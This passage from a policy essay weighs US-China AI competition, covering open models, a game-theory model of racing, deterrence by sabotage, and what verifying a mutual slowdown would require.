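The rival can also give its models away. Kumari cites figures from Fortune that Chinese open models made up 41% of downloads last year on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Some Chinese models could handle about 75% of the engineering tasks tracked by one company at around a fifth of the cost of American models. Cheap competition leaves American companies less income to spend on chips and research. The rival also gives up some secrecy, because American researchers can download and study the same models.

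At a summit in New Delhi in September, Chinese President Xi Jinping called on countries to encourage open source and proposed a global pact on AI governance, according to Mejor Informado's *Trump ignora llamados a frenar la IA*. But China may not keep its best models open. The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* cites reports that Beijing is considering tighter controls on exporting them. If Beijing imposes those controls, outsiders will find it harder to measure the gap, and the leading country will have to allow for a larger error when it decides how much of its lead it can give up.

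### The security dilemma

A country may arm itself only for protection, but its neighbours can't be sure of that, so they arm themselves too and everyone ends up less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Restrictions on a rival's AI can have the same effect. American officials may want a longer lead so that they have time to be careful, while Chinese officials see a country that is trying to keep them weak.

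Chinese state media read Amodei's proposal this way. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, China Daily wrote that the proposal's aims included blunting China's progress in AI, and compared it to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Global Times called it an attempt to curb China's AI development through technological barriers, Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Both papers are government mouthpieces, but their reading is plausible because Amodei openly wants to widen the lead. Chinese regulators do accept part of his argument and have warned that AI may go beyond human control.

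Fear of losing can make both sides careless. Rendall and colleagues warn that officials might tolerate a greater than 10% risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models this choice as a game between a frontrunner and a laggard. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A country that races and wins has an 85% chance of keeping control of its AI, and losing control costs C. In a simplified version, suppose the leader pauses. If the rival pauses as well, it stays behind and gets 1 − W. If it races and wins, it can expect 0.85 − 0.15 × C. It therefore wants to race if:

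0.85 − 0.15 × C > 1 − W

If the winner takes everything, W is 1, and the rival races unless it thinks losing control would be more than 5.7 times as bad as winning would be good. If winning brings only half as much advantage, the threshold falls to 2.3. Leaders who say everything depends on winning therefore make restraint harder for both sides.

Chip controls don't appear in this condition. They protect the leader by making the rival less likely to win if it races, but in this version they don't remove its reason to race. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* makes a similar criticism of Amodei, who spends three paragraphs of his September essay on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. Evidence about dangerous AI behaviour could raise the rival's estimate of C, and the leader can share much of it without revealing how to build a better model.

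### Deterrence by sabotage

A rival that expects to lose may attack the leader's project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a theory of deterrence on this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state close to building AI far superior to humans threatens all the others, because it may dominate them or lose control of the AI. The others would therefore sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks on its training runs and, if those failed, with physical attacks on its data centres. A state that expects this has less reason to race for a monopoly. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, has also outlined how a threat of sabotage might sustain cooperation between the United States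 and China.

The theory doesn't require either side to trust the other, and large data centres are hard to hide or defend. But a breakthrough in AI may be an idea that a few people are testing on ordinary servers, which would be harder to detect than a missile launch that is visible within minutes. A state could miss a breakthrough and attack too late, or attack a harmless project because of a false alarm.

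Sabotage may also achieve too little. A company that keeps copies of its unfinished weights in several places can resume training after an attack. A state would then have to strike again or destroy much of its rival's computing power, and bombing data centres in a country with nuclear weapons could start a far worse war. The threat of sabotage becomes less believable as the attack it requires gets larger.

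Strict secrecy makes these problems worse. RAND's security level 5 would keep out foreign spies, including those whose reports might reassure their government that no decisive breakthrough was near. It would also make covert sabotage harder, leaving the rival to choose between doing nothing and attacking more violently. A leader that adopts such security should give the rival another way to learn what the leader is doing. Otherwise, I think the idea of sabotage is more useful as a warning of what a frightened rival might try than as a plan for keeping the peace.

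### What a mutual slowdown would require

An agreement could provide more time than the lead alone, since neither side would fall behind by keeping it. Amodei describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. He thinks both sides must be able to verify an agreement thoroughly, unless it is so limited that cheating wouldn't bring a decisive military advantage.

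The two countries would first have to decide what to slow down. If they limited everyone to the compute used for the leader's newest model, the leader would have to stop increasing its compute at once, while the rival could continue until it caught up. If both stopped where they were, the rival would have to accept staying behind. Each side therefore has reason to prefer a different rule. They would also have to agree on what would start and end the slowdown and who would oversee it.

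Verification is the hardest part. The New Indian Express points out that the nuclear test ban of 1963 left out underground tests because nobody could detect them reliably from a distance. Later treaties limited missiles, which satellites could count. A data centre where AI is building its successor looks the same from outside as one where AI is answering users' questions. Inspectors would therefore need access to the sites, a list of where the advanced chips are, and some way to check what the chips are doing without learning the company's secrets. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the United States to speed up work on verification technology now, before anyone needs it.

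The leader can tolerate imperfect inspections. If it starts nine months ahead and inspections expose the rival's cheating within three months, it should still be about six months ahead when it finds out. The rival has no such margin, because three months of cheating by the leader would leave it 12 months behind instead of nine. The rival therefore has good reason to demand strict inspections, even if the leader's main worry is that the rival will refuse them.

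### Whether restrictions help or hinder an agreement

Supporters of restrictions think a larger lead would make an agreement easier to reach. Fist and colleagues argue that it would give the United States more leverage in negotiations and more time to manage the risks. Anthropic says that a lead of 12 to 24 months would help its efforts to discuss safety with Chinese experts. A long lead also makes it safer for the leader to take the first step, and a rival that can't win has less to lose by agreeing to stop.

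Ding replies that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation. They may also remove a means of verification. If future American chips could report how much training they were doing, inspectors could use them to monitor Chinese data centres, but only if China had bought them. Data centres running on Huawei's chips would need a separate system that both governments trusted. Ding also doubts that a large American lead necessarily makes AI safer.

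Both sides have a point, and much depends on whether the leader is willing to ease its chip controls in return for inspections. The controls give it leverage if it makes that offer, but China gains little by agreeing if it expects them to stay whatever it does. Amodei wants the United States to negotiate on safety while keeping its export controls, which leaves it less to offer. However, selling China large numbers of chips before inspections work would shorten the lead that makes it safe for the leader to slow down. Protecting model weights interferes less with negotiation, because the leader can keep those protections under any agreement.

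The two governments have so far tried something much smaller, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House took steps to set up with China in September. The hotline requires no inspections or changes to the chip controls. Within weeks, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down calls for broader cooperation.
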